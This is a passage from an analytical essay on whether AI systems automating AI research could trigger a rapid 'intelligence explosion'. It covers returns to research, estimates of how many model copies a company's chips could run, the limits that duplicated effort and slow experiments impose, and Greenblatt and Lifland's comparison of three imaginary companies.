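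The gap is smaller on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, because raising 9% to 15% would take a loop less than twice as strong. Much of the difference could come from how much one trusts Anthropic's staff. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents plausibly make the company's researchers more than twice as productive. The same method would require a loop about 3.5 times stronger if the gain were twofold, and about seven times stronger if it were 1.4 times, the low end of what technical workers told METR in a survey. So Naam's range doesn't require extreme assumptions, but it would be too pessimistic if the gain is well above twofold.

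Naam's main reason, given in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is that AI research faces diminishing returns at every step, and would even if AI did all the research and coding. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a related point from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. This evidence doesn't rule out an explosion, because diminishing returns stop the loop only if the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, progress accelerates in one version even though each doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before.

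Projecting the present loop forward from any curve that fits past data could also understate its future strength, because the loop could become several times stronger simply because AI takes over more of the work. Doubling the AI workforce adds little to total research effort while AI supplies a small share of it, but might nearly double the total once AI supplies nearly all of the thinking, unless experiments hold it back.

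Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects something similar because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 he credited it with solving one of the field's most famous open problems. A trend fitted to AI's mathematical ability in 2023 would probably not have predicted this. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and offers many easy gains. But the two may be less alike than he thinks, because AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

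Naam accepts that better data could change his estimate. He also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. But according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

Even if an acceleration shows up in measurements, it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building much more than others. If two processes each used half of a developer's compute and AI could improve only one of them, even eliminating that process's compute use would only halve the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its potential speed, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as running existing models faster,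 so the first acceleration could be brief.

### Doing more tasks and doing them with less compute

The models discussed so far treat research labour as a single quantity that can grow through either better workers or more of them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

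Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If a model that can already write code starts writing better code with the same compute, that counts as efficiency.

An explosion requires fast enough progress both in reducing the compute AI needs and in expanding the range of research tasks it can do. In the long run, the slower of the two determines the overall pace. If AI needed almost no compute to run but still couldn't do a tenth of the tasks that research requires, the company would soon have more automated work than it could use and would have to wait for people to finish the rest. If AI learned to do nearly everything but needed as much compute as before, the company would have to spread the same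 number of AI workers over more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both have to be above 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is only slightly above 1 because AI has become about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while research labour at leading companies has grown almost as fast, by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

The estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. It starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Based on the lengths of 96 METR tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

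The capability estimate treats METR's tasks as a fair sample of AI research. Real research probably contains more long and vague tasks, so the true return may be lower. But even with the least favourable pattern of task lengths that Tadepalli considers, the return is about 1.4 if nothing else changes.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves also mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with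 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Researchers disagree widely about that speed. One study of open models found that the compute needed for a given score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. In another study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an almost 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. The gain that didn't depend on scale was only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year.

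The most serious objection to an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips may be that better algorithms might help only up to a limit that depends on training compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this extreme case in an appendix. In that case, a developer that stopped adding chips would reach the limit and stall, however good its researchers were.

They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, which is that developers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger scales because they were always about to get more chips. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for a different kind of improvement. We can't test this with past data, because leading developers have never had to stop adding chips for long.

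Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop. It assumes that people always do some of the work, and it counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency. Fully automated research might therefore go faster than the model suggests, if it had enough compute for experiments.

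### How far software could go

An r above 1 would matter little if software were already close to its limits. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect a limit just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. Similarly, humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, but are presumably not the most intelligent that could exist.

Forethought's guess of a trillionfold gain in efficiency amounts to about 40 doublings. Forethought also estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software gains) has produced roughly one generation of improvement in GPT models. At that rate, better software could take AI about four generations further without any new chips.

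Some of that room is more plausible than the rest. By Forethought's estimates, training the first expert-level AI would take about 100,000 times as much compute as human learning. Human brains show that learning with so little compute is possible, although evolution had already supplied some of what each person would otherwise have to learn. The remaining factor of ten million would require software that learns far more efficiently than people do, and there is no working example of that.

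Even the 100,000-fold gain would exceed one and a half GPT generations. If the first doubling took 30 days, AI researchers could achieve that gain in about eight months if r stayed at 1.2, but would need about 33 years if r stayed at 0.7. In the slower case, a developer could get there much sooner by buying more chips.

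## Whether a million copies could be run, and how much they would add

The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how fast its chips calculate and how much calculation each researcher needs. For each token the model writes, the chips do about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every active parameter, meaning every internal number the model uses for that token. Many large models leave most of their parameters unused for any given token.

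A group of chips stores the model once and uses it to work on many streams of text at the same time. Each stream is a "copy", so the chips don't need a separate model for each researcher.

### The arithmetic of copies and watts

The number of copies follows from a simple formula:

Copies = usable FLOP per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

Suppose a company sets aside 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. Its model has 100 billion active parameters, and each copy generates 50 tokens a second.

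1. At peak speed, the chips would together perform 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 20% of their peak, 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second are usable.
3. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a copy writing 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ FLOP per second.
4. Dividing the usable total by this figure gives 4 million copies.

If the data centre draws 300 megawatts, each copy uses about 75 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. A million copies would need 50,000 chips and 75 megawatts. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana has about fifteen times that capacity.

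The example is fairly close to reality. It allows 1,500 watts for each H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025 that work out to about 1,100. The example's 200,000 chips would have been about an eighth of what OpenAI had then.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though, and several of them could cut it by a factor of ten or more.

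| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 4 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 1.3 million |
| Chips reach 5% of their peak speed | 1 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 400,000 |
| 1 trillion active parameters and 5% of peak speed | 100,000 |

The milder changes are realistic. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and that chips run at 5 to 30% of their peak. Nobody knows how large a model would have to be to replace the best human researchers, so the trillion-parameter figure is only a guess at a bad case.

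Long inputs can reduce the number of copies as much as a large model does. Epoch AI calculated how fast the 3.4 million most advanced Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could run the open model Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, the total fell to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it fell to 500 million. At the same rates, 200,000 of these chips could run about 24 million copies at 50 tokens a second with the shortest inputs, but only about 600,000 with the longest.

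Coding agents mostly fall in between. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware test that replays real coding sessions, with requests averaging about 27,000 tokens and reaching about 131,000. At 25,000 tokens, the same 200,000 chips could run about 7 million copies. But a researcher keeping months of experiments in mind would probably need longer texts than an agent fixing a single bug.

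The figure for the longest texts may still be too low for agents, because Epoch AI's calculation has the chips process the whole text again for every 1,000 tokens of output. An agent mostly rereads what it has already read, and the chips can keep a stored record of that text, which saves calculation but takes up memory. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of agents' tokens came from stored text, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* in Tom's Hardware.

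Epoch AI's numbers also show how much memory each agent needs. Kimi K2.6 stores text unusually compactly, with 128,000 tokens taking up about 4.5 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory, and the model itself takes up about 500 gigabytes. The rest has room for nearly 2,900 agents with 128,000 tokens each, or about 40 per chip, so 200,000 chips could hold about 8 million agents. If each agent needed a million tokens, the same chips could hold only about a million agents. With a model that stores text less compactly, they would hold even fewer.

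Real systems also produce less than calculations like these predict. Epoch AI has since built an index of how many agents a chip can serve, assuming 262,000 tokens of stored text per request. When it tested the index on another open model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips generated only about half as many tokens as predicted, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings.

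Many models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, which reduces how much each copy gets done but not how many copies can run. If a hard research problem takes ten times as many tokens as an ordinary one, 4 million copies would solve hard problems only as fast as 400,000 would solve ordinary ones.

### Published estimates

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI takes this into account by counting workers instead of copies. Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 could write each day in 2025, using two methods. It got 10 to 100 trillion from the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI seemed to use for inference, and about 20 trillion from the number and likely length of ChatGPT messages. The combined estimate was 19 trillion, close to the 17 trillion that the 4 million copies in the example would write.

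It is harder to say how many tokens make up a day of human work. Epoch AI again tried two methods:

- People think at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5's daily output equal to that of about 80 million people.
- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that took a person an hour. A working day would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same output would equal that of 2.4 to 24 million people.

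Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The method based on METR's tasks seems more relevant to research, because it measures finished work rather than speed of thought. By that measure, one copy writing 50 tokens a second around the clock does half a day to five days of human work each day.

Even then, the estimate of 7 million workers covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced even one researcher. It also includes all the chips that OpenAI seemed to devote to inference, most of which were presumably serving customers. A company that gave a tenth of that capacity to its own research would have had about 700,000 workers.

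Other estimates use different units, so they look further apart than they are.

- *Counting AGIs*, an online essay, quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each writing 10 words a second.
- AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a leading company about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, on 6% of its compute. Each writes 500 words a second, which the forecast treats as 50 times human thinking speed. In total, they would write about 170 times as many words as the GPT-4 copies.
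- A simpler method divides a company's compute by the brain's. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 were worth only about 100,000 people.

The most recent and highest estimate is from October 2026, when Jason Li calculated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A company with a tenth of this world total could run 3 to 17 million. The chips sold by mid-2026 could serve 4.6 times as many agents as those sold a year earlier, although their peak speed had grown only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow because Nvidia's next generation of chips will raise the number of agents per chip much less than the last one did.

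So a leading company could probably run a million copies of a model like today's without a new power station. Whether it could run a million copies of a model as good as the best human researchers depends on how large and slow that model is. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a company that could run only 80,000 copies at first could run a million a year later for the same money.

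### Duplicated effort

A company that suddenly had a million researchers would have about a hundred times as many people as all the leading AI companies employ now. Epoch AI puts their combined staff at around 10,000, and many of those aren't researchers. The company wouldn't make a hundred times as many discoveries, partly because some of the new researchers would duplicate others' work.

Suppose there are 1,000 promising ideas to test, and each researcher picks one at random. With 1,000 researchers, about 632 of the ideas get tested, because many people pick the same ones. With 10,000 researchers, almost all 1,000 get tested. Ten times as many researchers test only about 58% more ideas, and increasing their number to a million would add almost nothing.

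Any kind of research can involve duplicated work, and making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the difference between research and making goods. Doubling everything that goes into making goods can at least double the output, since a second factory can do the same thing as the first, but doubling everything that goes into research helps only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

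A shared list would remove simple duplication. If each researcher crossed an idea off the list before starting on it, 1,000 researchers could cover all 1,000 ideas. But the other 999,000 would have to test less promising ideas or split the good ones into smaller pieces. Both would be useful, though each extra researcher would probably add less than the one before.

Economists often summarise these losses with the parallelisation exponent, λ. If N researchers work at once, their combined output per month is proportional to N^λ. Doubling the number of researchers doubles output if λ = 1 and adds nothing if λ = 0. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 equally good researchers multiplies output by 1,000^λ.

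| λ | Gain from 1,000 times as many researchers | Increase in researchers needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 8 times | about 2,150 times |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 100,000 times |

Even the lower values of λ allow a large effect. If λ is 0.3, a million researchers lose more than 99% of the extra output that perfect teamwork would give, but they still do in a year what 1,000 would do in eight. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of ten years of progress in one, from a workforce 100,000 times larger, requires a λ of only 0.2.

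### Steps that have to wait

λ describes average losses, but it doesn't say what causes them. One cause is that some steps can't begin until others have finished. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on a single project. If s is the share of the work that has to happen in order, N workers can finish the project at most this many times faster than one worker:

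Speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

As N grows, the second part of the sum shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ s. If 5% of the work must happen in order, no number of workers can make the project more than 20 times faster.

Suppose a project would take one person 100 years, including five years of steps that have to be done one after another. If the rest of the work could be divided evenly, a team of 20 would need almost ten years, and a team of 1,000 would need five years and about five weeks. A team of a million would need five years and about 50 minutes, so the extra 999,000 people would save only about five weeks.

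This is much worse than the table for λ suggests, because the company already had 1,000 people, who had achieved nearly all of the possible speedup. But the 5% could also be a share of calendar time. If a team of 1,000 takes two years and spends only five weeks on steps it can't divide, a million researchers might finish up to 20 times sooner. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to AI research therefore has to say what the percentage is a share of.

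At Anthropic, AI now writes most of the code and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If review took a quarter of the time needed to finish a piece of software, even instant coding would make the whole job at most four times faster. If people trusted AI enough to let it review the code too, the limit would move to the next slowest step.

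In AI research, that step is often an experiment. Trammell points out that some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it can't make each one arbitrarily short. It also can't avoid the wait by trying every combination of parameter settings at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has so many possible combinations that storing them all with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

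Amdahl's law understates the benefit of more researchers in one respect, because it deals with a single project of fixed size. A million researchers could work on thousands of projects at once. No project would finish sooner than its slowest chain of steps allowed, but many more would finish each month. This helps as long as the projects don't depend on one another. If 1,000 projects each make training 0.1% cheaper in a different way, a company can pursue them all together and combine the results. But it would have to do them one after another if each needed the model that the last one produced.

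### A ceiling that moves

The formula with λ has the opposite fault. As long as λ is above zero, it implies that enough researchers could speed up progress by any amount. With λ = 0.3, for example, 10 billion times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of a team of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster. However many engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line might let them test many changes at once, but they would have to build the simulation first.

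He therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers a research effort can use productively at any moment. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools for dividing up work and bringing it back together. Examples include simulators and Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools for coordinating them.

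This changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. It is no longer enough for r, the returns to research, to be above 1, because the ceiling has to keep rising too. Trammell describes three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the amount of research effort, it never matters, and the usual result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
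- If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising.

Trammell still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion. His argument doesn't show where the ceiling is, and it could be well above a million. But the argument does mean that predictions of an explosion's speed based on past growth alone leave out the ceiling.

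### Why λ is so hard to measure

λ would be easy to measure if a field sometimes multiplied its researchers by 1,000 overnight. In practice, research staffs grow gradually, and over the same years the remaining ideas get harder to find. Slow progress might mean that the extra researchers got in each other's way, or that they all did useful work on harder problems.

The standard growth model shows why the two are hard to separate using past data. In this model, software efficiency, S, grows at a percentage rate proportional to N^λ ÷ S^β, where N is the number of researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If N and S both grow at steady rates, S's growth rate divided by N's equals λ ÷ β, which is r. Data from steady growth can therefore be used to estimate r but not λ.

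If λ and β are both 1, then r is 1, and a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress a thousandfold at first. If they are both 0.3, r is still 1 and the model would fit the same past data, but the same increase speeds up progress only eightfold at first.

λ also affects what happens after the first jump. The threshold for acceleration stays at r = 1, but each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, this factor is 0.89 if λ is 1, but about 0.97 if λ is 0.3. Starting from a first doubling of 30 days, a thousandfold improvement takes about six months with the higher λ and eight and a half with the lower one. The larger effect is probably on the first doubling itself, which would take much longer if a million new researchers brought only an eightfold speedup.

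Even good estimates from the past might not apply to a million copies. Economists developed the growth model for whole economies, where the number of researchers rises by a few per cent a year. A thousandfold jump is far beyond anything they have observed. The values of 0.3 and 0.5 are therefore useful for seeing how much λ matters, but neither is a measurement of how AI researchers work together.

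Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Because every group would start from the same point and have the same deadline, the comparison wouldn't be distorted by ideas getting harder to find over the years. The experiment could also show when additional agents start duplicating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

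Trammell also proposes a test that needs no new agents. Enthusiasts have been competing to train a small model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible, and they have kept a history of the improvements. In a passage from his longer paper, reproduced in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological*, he suggests checking whether each improvement works by itself. If most do, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if they work only in combination, researchers probably had to find them one after another.

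The second proposal seems easier to carry out, but its answer may be too optimistic. A small model trains quickly on a few chips, so the researchers rarely have to wait for one another. Improving a leading model may depend much more on results from earlier large runs.

### Whether copies of one model count as many minds

Human researchers differ in training, taste and temperament, and tend to make different mistakes. Copies of one model start with the same parameters. Their output still varies, because the software usually picks each token partly at random and each copy can read different material. But they share blind spots, and given the same problem they may favour the same few approaches. Nathan Lambert gave this as one reason each extra agent adds less than the one before.

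Trammell agrees that today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. He writes that it would matter even if every copy of Claude were as brilliant as Einstein, because a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Einstein and Bohr argued about the theory for decades, while a hundred copies of Einstein might have agreed too soon.

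A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much correlated errors could limit the benefit of extra copies. Suppose a company asks n copies to predict how well a new training method will work and averages their answers. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, the average is only as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters of the same quality. A million copies would be equivalent to about ten independent forecasters if the correlation were 0.1, and only about 100 even if it were 0.01.

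But this applies to pooled judgement, and much research doesn't depend on that. If a company has 10,000 different programs to speed up, it doesn't matter that the 10,000 copies working on them think alike, as long as each can do the job. Thinking alike matters much more when the copies have to choose among research directions, because they may all choose the same wrong one. A million copies might therefore do close to as much engineering as a million different engineers, but choose research directions only about as well as a handful of different research directors.

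A company could try to make its copies more varied by giving them different instructions or different histories to read, or by training separate versions on different data. Trammell expects that such methods could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain. But each separately trained version needs its own training run and its own space in memory, and a version that thinks very differently from the best one may also be worse at research.

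### What copies can do that people can't

Human experience may also make λ look too low. When a research organisation grows from 1,000 people to a million, it has to hire less able people and spend years training them. Some of the best leave to start competing companies. Managers pass on information slowly and lose some of it. λ measured from human research reflects at least some of these losses.

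A company that copies its best AI researcher avoids most of these problems. Every copy is as good as the original and can start with everything the original knew about the project. The copies don't need years of education, and they can share code and experiment records immediately. Trammell adds that they presumably won't be tempted to leave for a rival. He expects the change from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together productively.

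The copies can also learn from one another. If a human researcher spends a month finding that a method fails, most of the field may never hear about it, because journals seldom publish failures. A million copies could record every failure in one database and search it before starting anything new. If a company then trained its next model on those records, every copy of that model would start with the experience of the whole workforce. Epoch AI thinks millions of digital workers who shared what they learned could acquire missing skills very quickly.

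Reading takes time even for an AI. If a million copies each wrote one page of results a day, no copy could read them all. A million pages come to hundreds of millions of tokens, so a copy reading 128,000 tokens at a time would have to go through thousands of batches every day. The company would need other copies to summarise and sort the results, and the summaries would leave things out. A million AI researchers would still need something like management, though it could be much faster than human management.

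*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological* suggests that AI systems could exchange their internal states directly instead of writing to each other, though only in the longer term, and that this would probably solve the problem of coordinating the copies. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

The reply is convincing about waste from hiring, training and office politics. It is less convincing about the declining value of each extra idea, because a company with perfect communication would still test its best ideas first. It doesn't address steps that depend on a result nobody has yet. To speed up those steps, a company needs faster chips, shorter experiments or copies that think faster, and adding copies provides none of these.

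A sensible company probably wouldn't run as many copies as it could. If λ is 0.3, running half a million copies instead of a million cuts their output by only about 19%. If λ is 0.5, it cuts output by 29%. Halving the number of copies would free 25,000 chips in the first example, and the company could use those chips to test some of the remaining copies' ideas.

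## Whether thinking faster than humans changes the result

Fifteen copies of a model that each write 50 tokens a second produce as much text as one copy writing 750. But if a problem takes 15 steps, and each step depends on the one before, the slow copies must work on one step at a time, while the fast copy finishes all 15 in the time a slow copy takes to finish the first.

Faster thinking can therefore shorten the sequential steps that set the limit in Amdahl's law, which extra workers can't do. It can do so only if those steps consist of thinking rather than waiting for a training run.

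### A project with thinking and waiting

Suppose a human team finishes a project in 100 days, spending 60 days thinking and coding and 40 waiting for runs to finish. Researchers who think 50 times faster do the 60 days of work in 1.2 days, but they still wait 40 days. They finish the project in about 41 days, which is 2.4 times faster.

| Change to the project | Thinking (days) | Waiting (days) | Total (days) | Speedup |
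|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking 50 times faster | 1.2 | 40 | 41.2 | 2.4 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 50 times faster, half of the runs started earlier | 1.2 | 20 | 21.2 | 4.7 |
| 50 times faster, runs a quarter as long | 1.2 | 10 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 50 times faster, with both changes to the runs | 1.2 | 5 | 6.2 | 16 |

Starting runs earlier works if some of them don't depend on the others' results. If half don't, the team can run that half alongside the rest and wait only 20 days. This uses the same total chip time but twice as many chips at once, so the company needs spare chips.

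Smaller runs help the fast team even more in this example, if the team still learns enough from them. Cutting the runs to a quarter of their length takes the fast team from 41 days to 11, which is 3.7 times faster, but takes a human team from 100 days to 70, which is only 1.4 times faster. Fast researchers would therefore have much more reason to look for quick experiments, and the time that human researchers now spend waiting may be a poor guide to how long AI researchers would wait.

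### Greenblatt and Lifland's three companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, compare three imaginary companies that use the same total compute but have very different staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
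| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company after rapid hiring | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip use (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 copies that each work 50 times faster than a person. Each copy does 50 years of work in one calendar year, so the table spreads the year's chip use over 50 years.

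The comparison is meant to test whether people's expectations are consistent. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. They argue that if slower, fewer and weaker researchers would hold a company back that much, then faster, more numerous and better ones should speed it up by at least a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. At that speed, they expect at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year.

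They allow for duplicated effort by making the two changes in staff unequal. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger one, each changes output by a factor of about three. Their argument depends mostly on speed. They note that even with an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be worth only about as much as working five times as fast.

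The 100-day project shows how the argument could fail. If its researchers thought 50 times more slowly, the project would take 3,040 days, or about 30 times as long. If they thought 50 times faster, they would finish it only 2.4 times faster. So someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would gain little from its speed.

Greenblatt and Lifland answer this kind of objection by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could also look at their own research and suspect that faster thinking would add little, and they would be wrong. Unless we have evidence that human research is close to some limit, we should expect a further 50-fold speedup to help about as much as the jump from the aliens' speed to ours.

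But a company could get some of this evidence by counting the days its projects spend waiting. The aliens would find that runs took up only about 1% of a 3,040-day project, so they would have good reason to expect large gains from speed. However, the 40% in the example is an assumption, and the share would change as researchers adapted their experiments to their own speed. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that real experiments could settle the matter, but doubt that anyone can settle it just by analysing how AI research works.

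### Whether large experiments are the real limit

A company might already have a sensible balance between researchers and chips, in which case speeding up only the researchers might help much less than slowing them down would hurt. Similarly, a wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but 100 times the usual water wouldn't add much to the harvest on the same land. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much for AI research. The field's compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and progress continued without any fixed balance between compute and people.

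A commenter on the post replied that the real limit is the number of near-frontier experiments, which use models close in size to the largest ones. The largest models grew along with the compute, so companies couldn't run many more of these experiments than before. If this is right, the history since AlexNet doesn't show that researchers can do without near-frontier experiments.

These trials could be scarce, judging by the post's own numbers. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI that took about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and another commenter guesses that developers usually test new training methods at no less than a hundredth of full size, or 10²⁶ FLOP here. At 40% of their peak speed, 10 million H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. If half of this went to trials of that size, each company could run about 600 a year. NormalCorp would have one trial for every six or seven researchers,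 and AutomatedCorp one for every 300 or so.

Greenblatt offered two replies. First, developers still use transformers, the basic design of most language models, even though researchers discovered them using much smaller models. If researchers could learn only from large trials, such past discoveries should be nearly useless today. Second, AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model, trained on perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, so that it could run many trials near full size. That model would use a thousandth of the training compute, a loss Greenblatt equates to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. At 20 times the normal pace, the company would make that up in less than three months.

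The second reply assumes that experiments on small models can reveal enough. The commenter doubts this and asks whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led researchers to develop reasoning models. Models that small may be too weak to show whether such an idea works. The reply is more convincing for ideas that make training more efficient at every size than for abilities that appear only in large models.

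Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and would hardly know how to use them. Current methods suit the current mix of people and chips. A company that had always been short of researchers would have automated far more of its testing, so it would do better than one that suddenly lost most of its staff. The comparison therefore exaggerates the slowdown at SlowCorp, and so also the predicted speedup at AutomatedCorp. I would treat the factor of 20 as an informed guess, not an estimate derived from the comparison.

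### How fast models run now

A few years ago, developers thought 10 tokens a second was fast enough because it matched human reading speed, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*. Agents have changed this because each of their steps has to wait for the previous one, so the delays add up, as Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* explained in June 2026.

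In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which writes over 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* notes that it is a smaller model, so users gave up some ability for the speed. Six months later, in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI announced that the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. That is up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of around 54 tokens a second. By November, OpenAI also offered Ultrafast to developers for its new top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*.

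These speeds may already be close to what AutomatedCorp needs. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work on METR's tasks. At that rate, one copy writing 750 tokens a second around the clock would do 8 to 81 human working days of such tasks each day. Greenblatt and Lifland's fiftyfold speed, which also counts round-the-clock work, falls within this range. But the calculation leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for programs to run, and it covers only tasks that the model can do.

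### Why more speed costs more

In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculates how fast chips can run a model and what that speed costs. One of his examples is Llama 3 70B, an open model whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes.

1. An H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes of memory a second, so a single chip would need 42 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token, even if it had room for the whole model.
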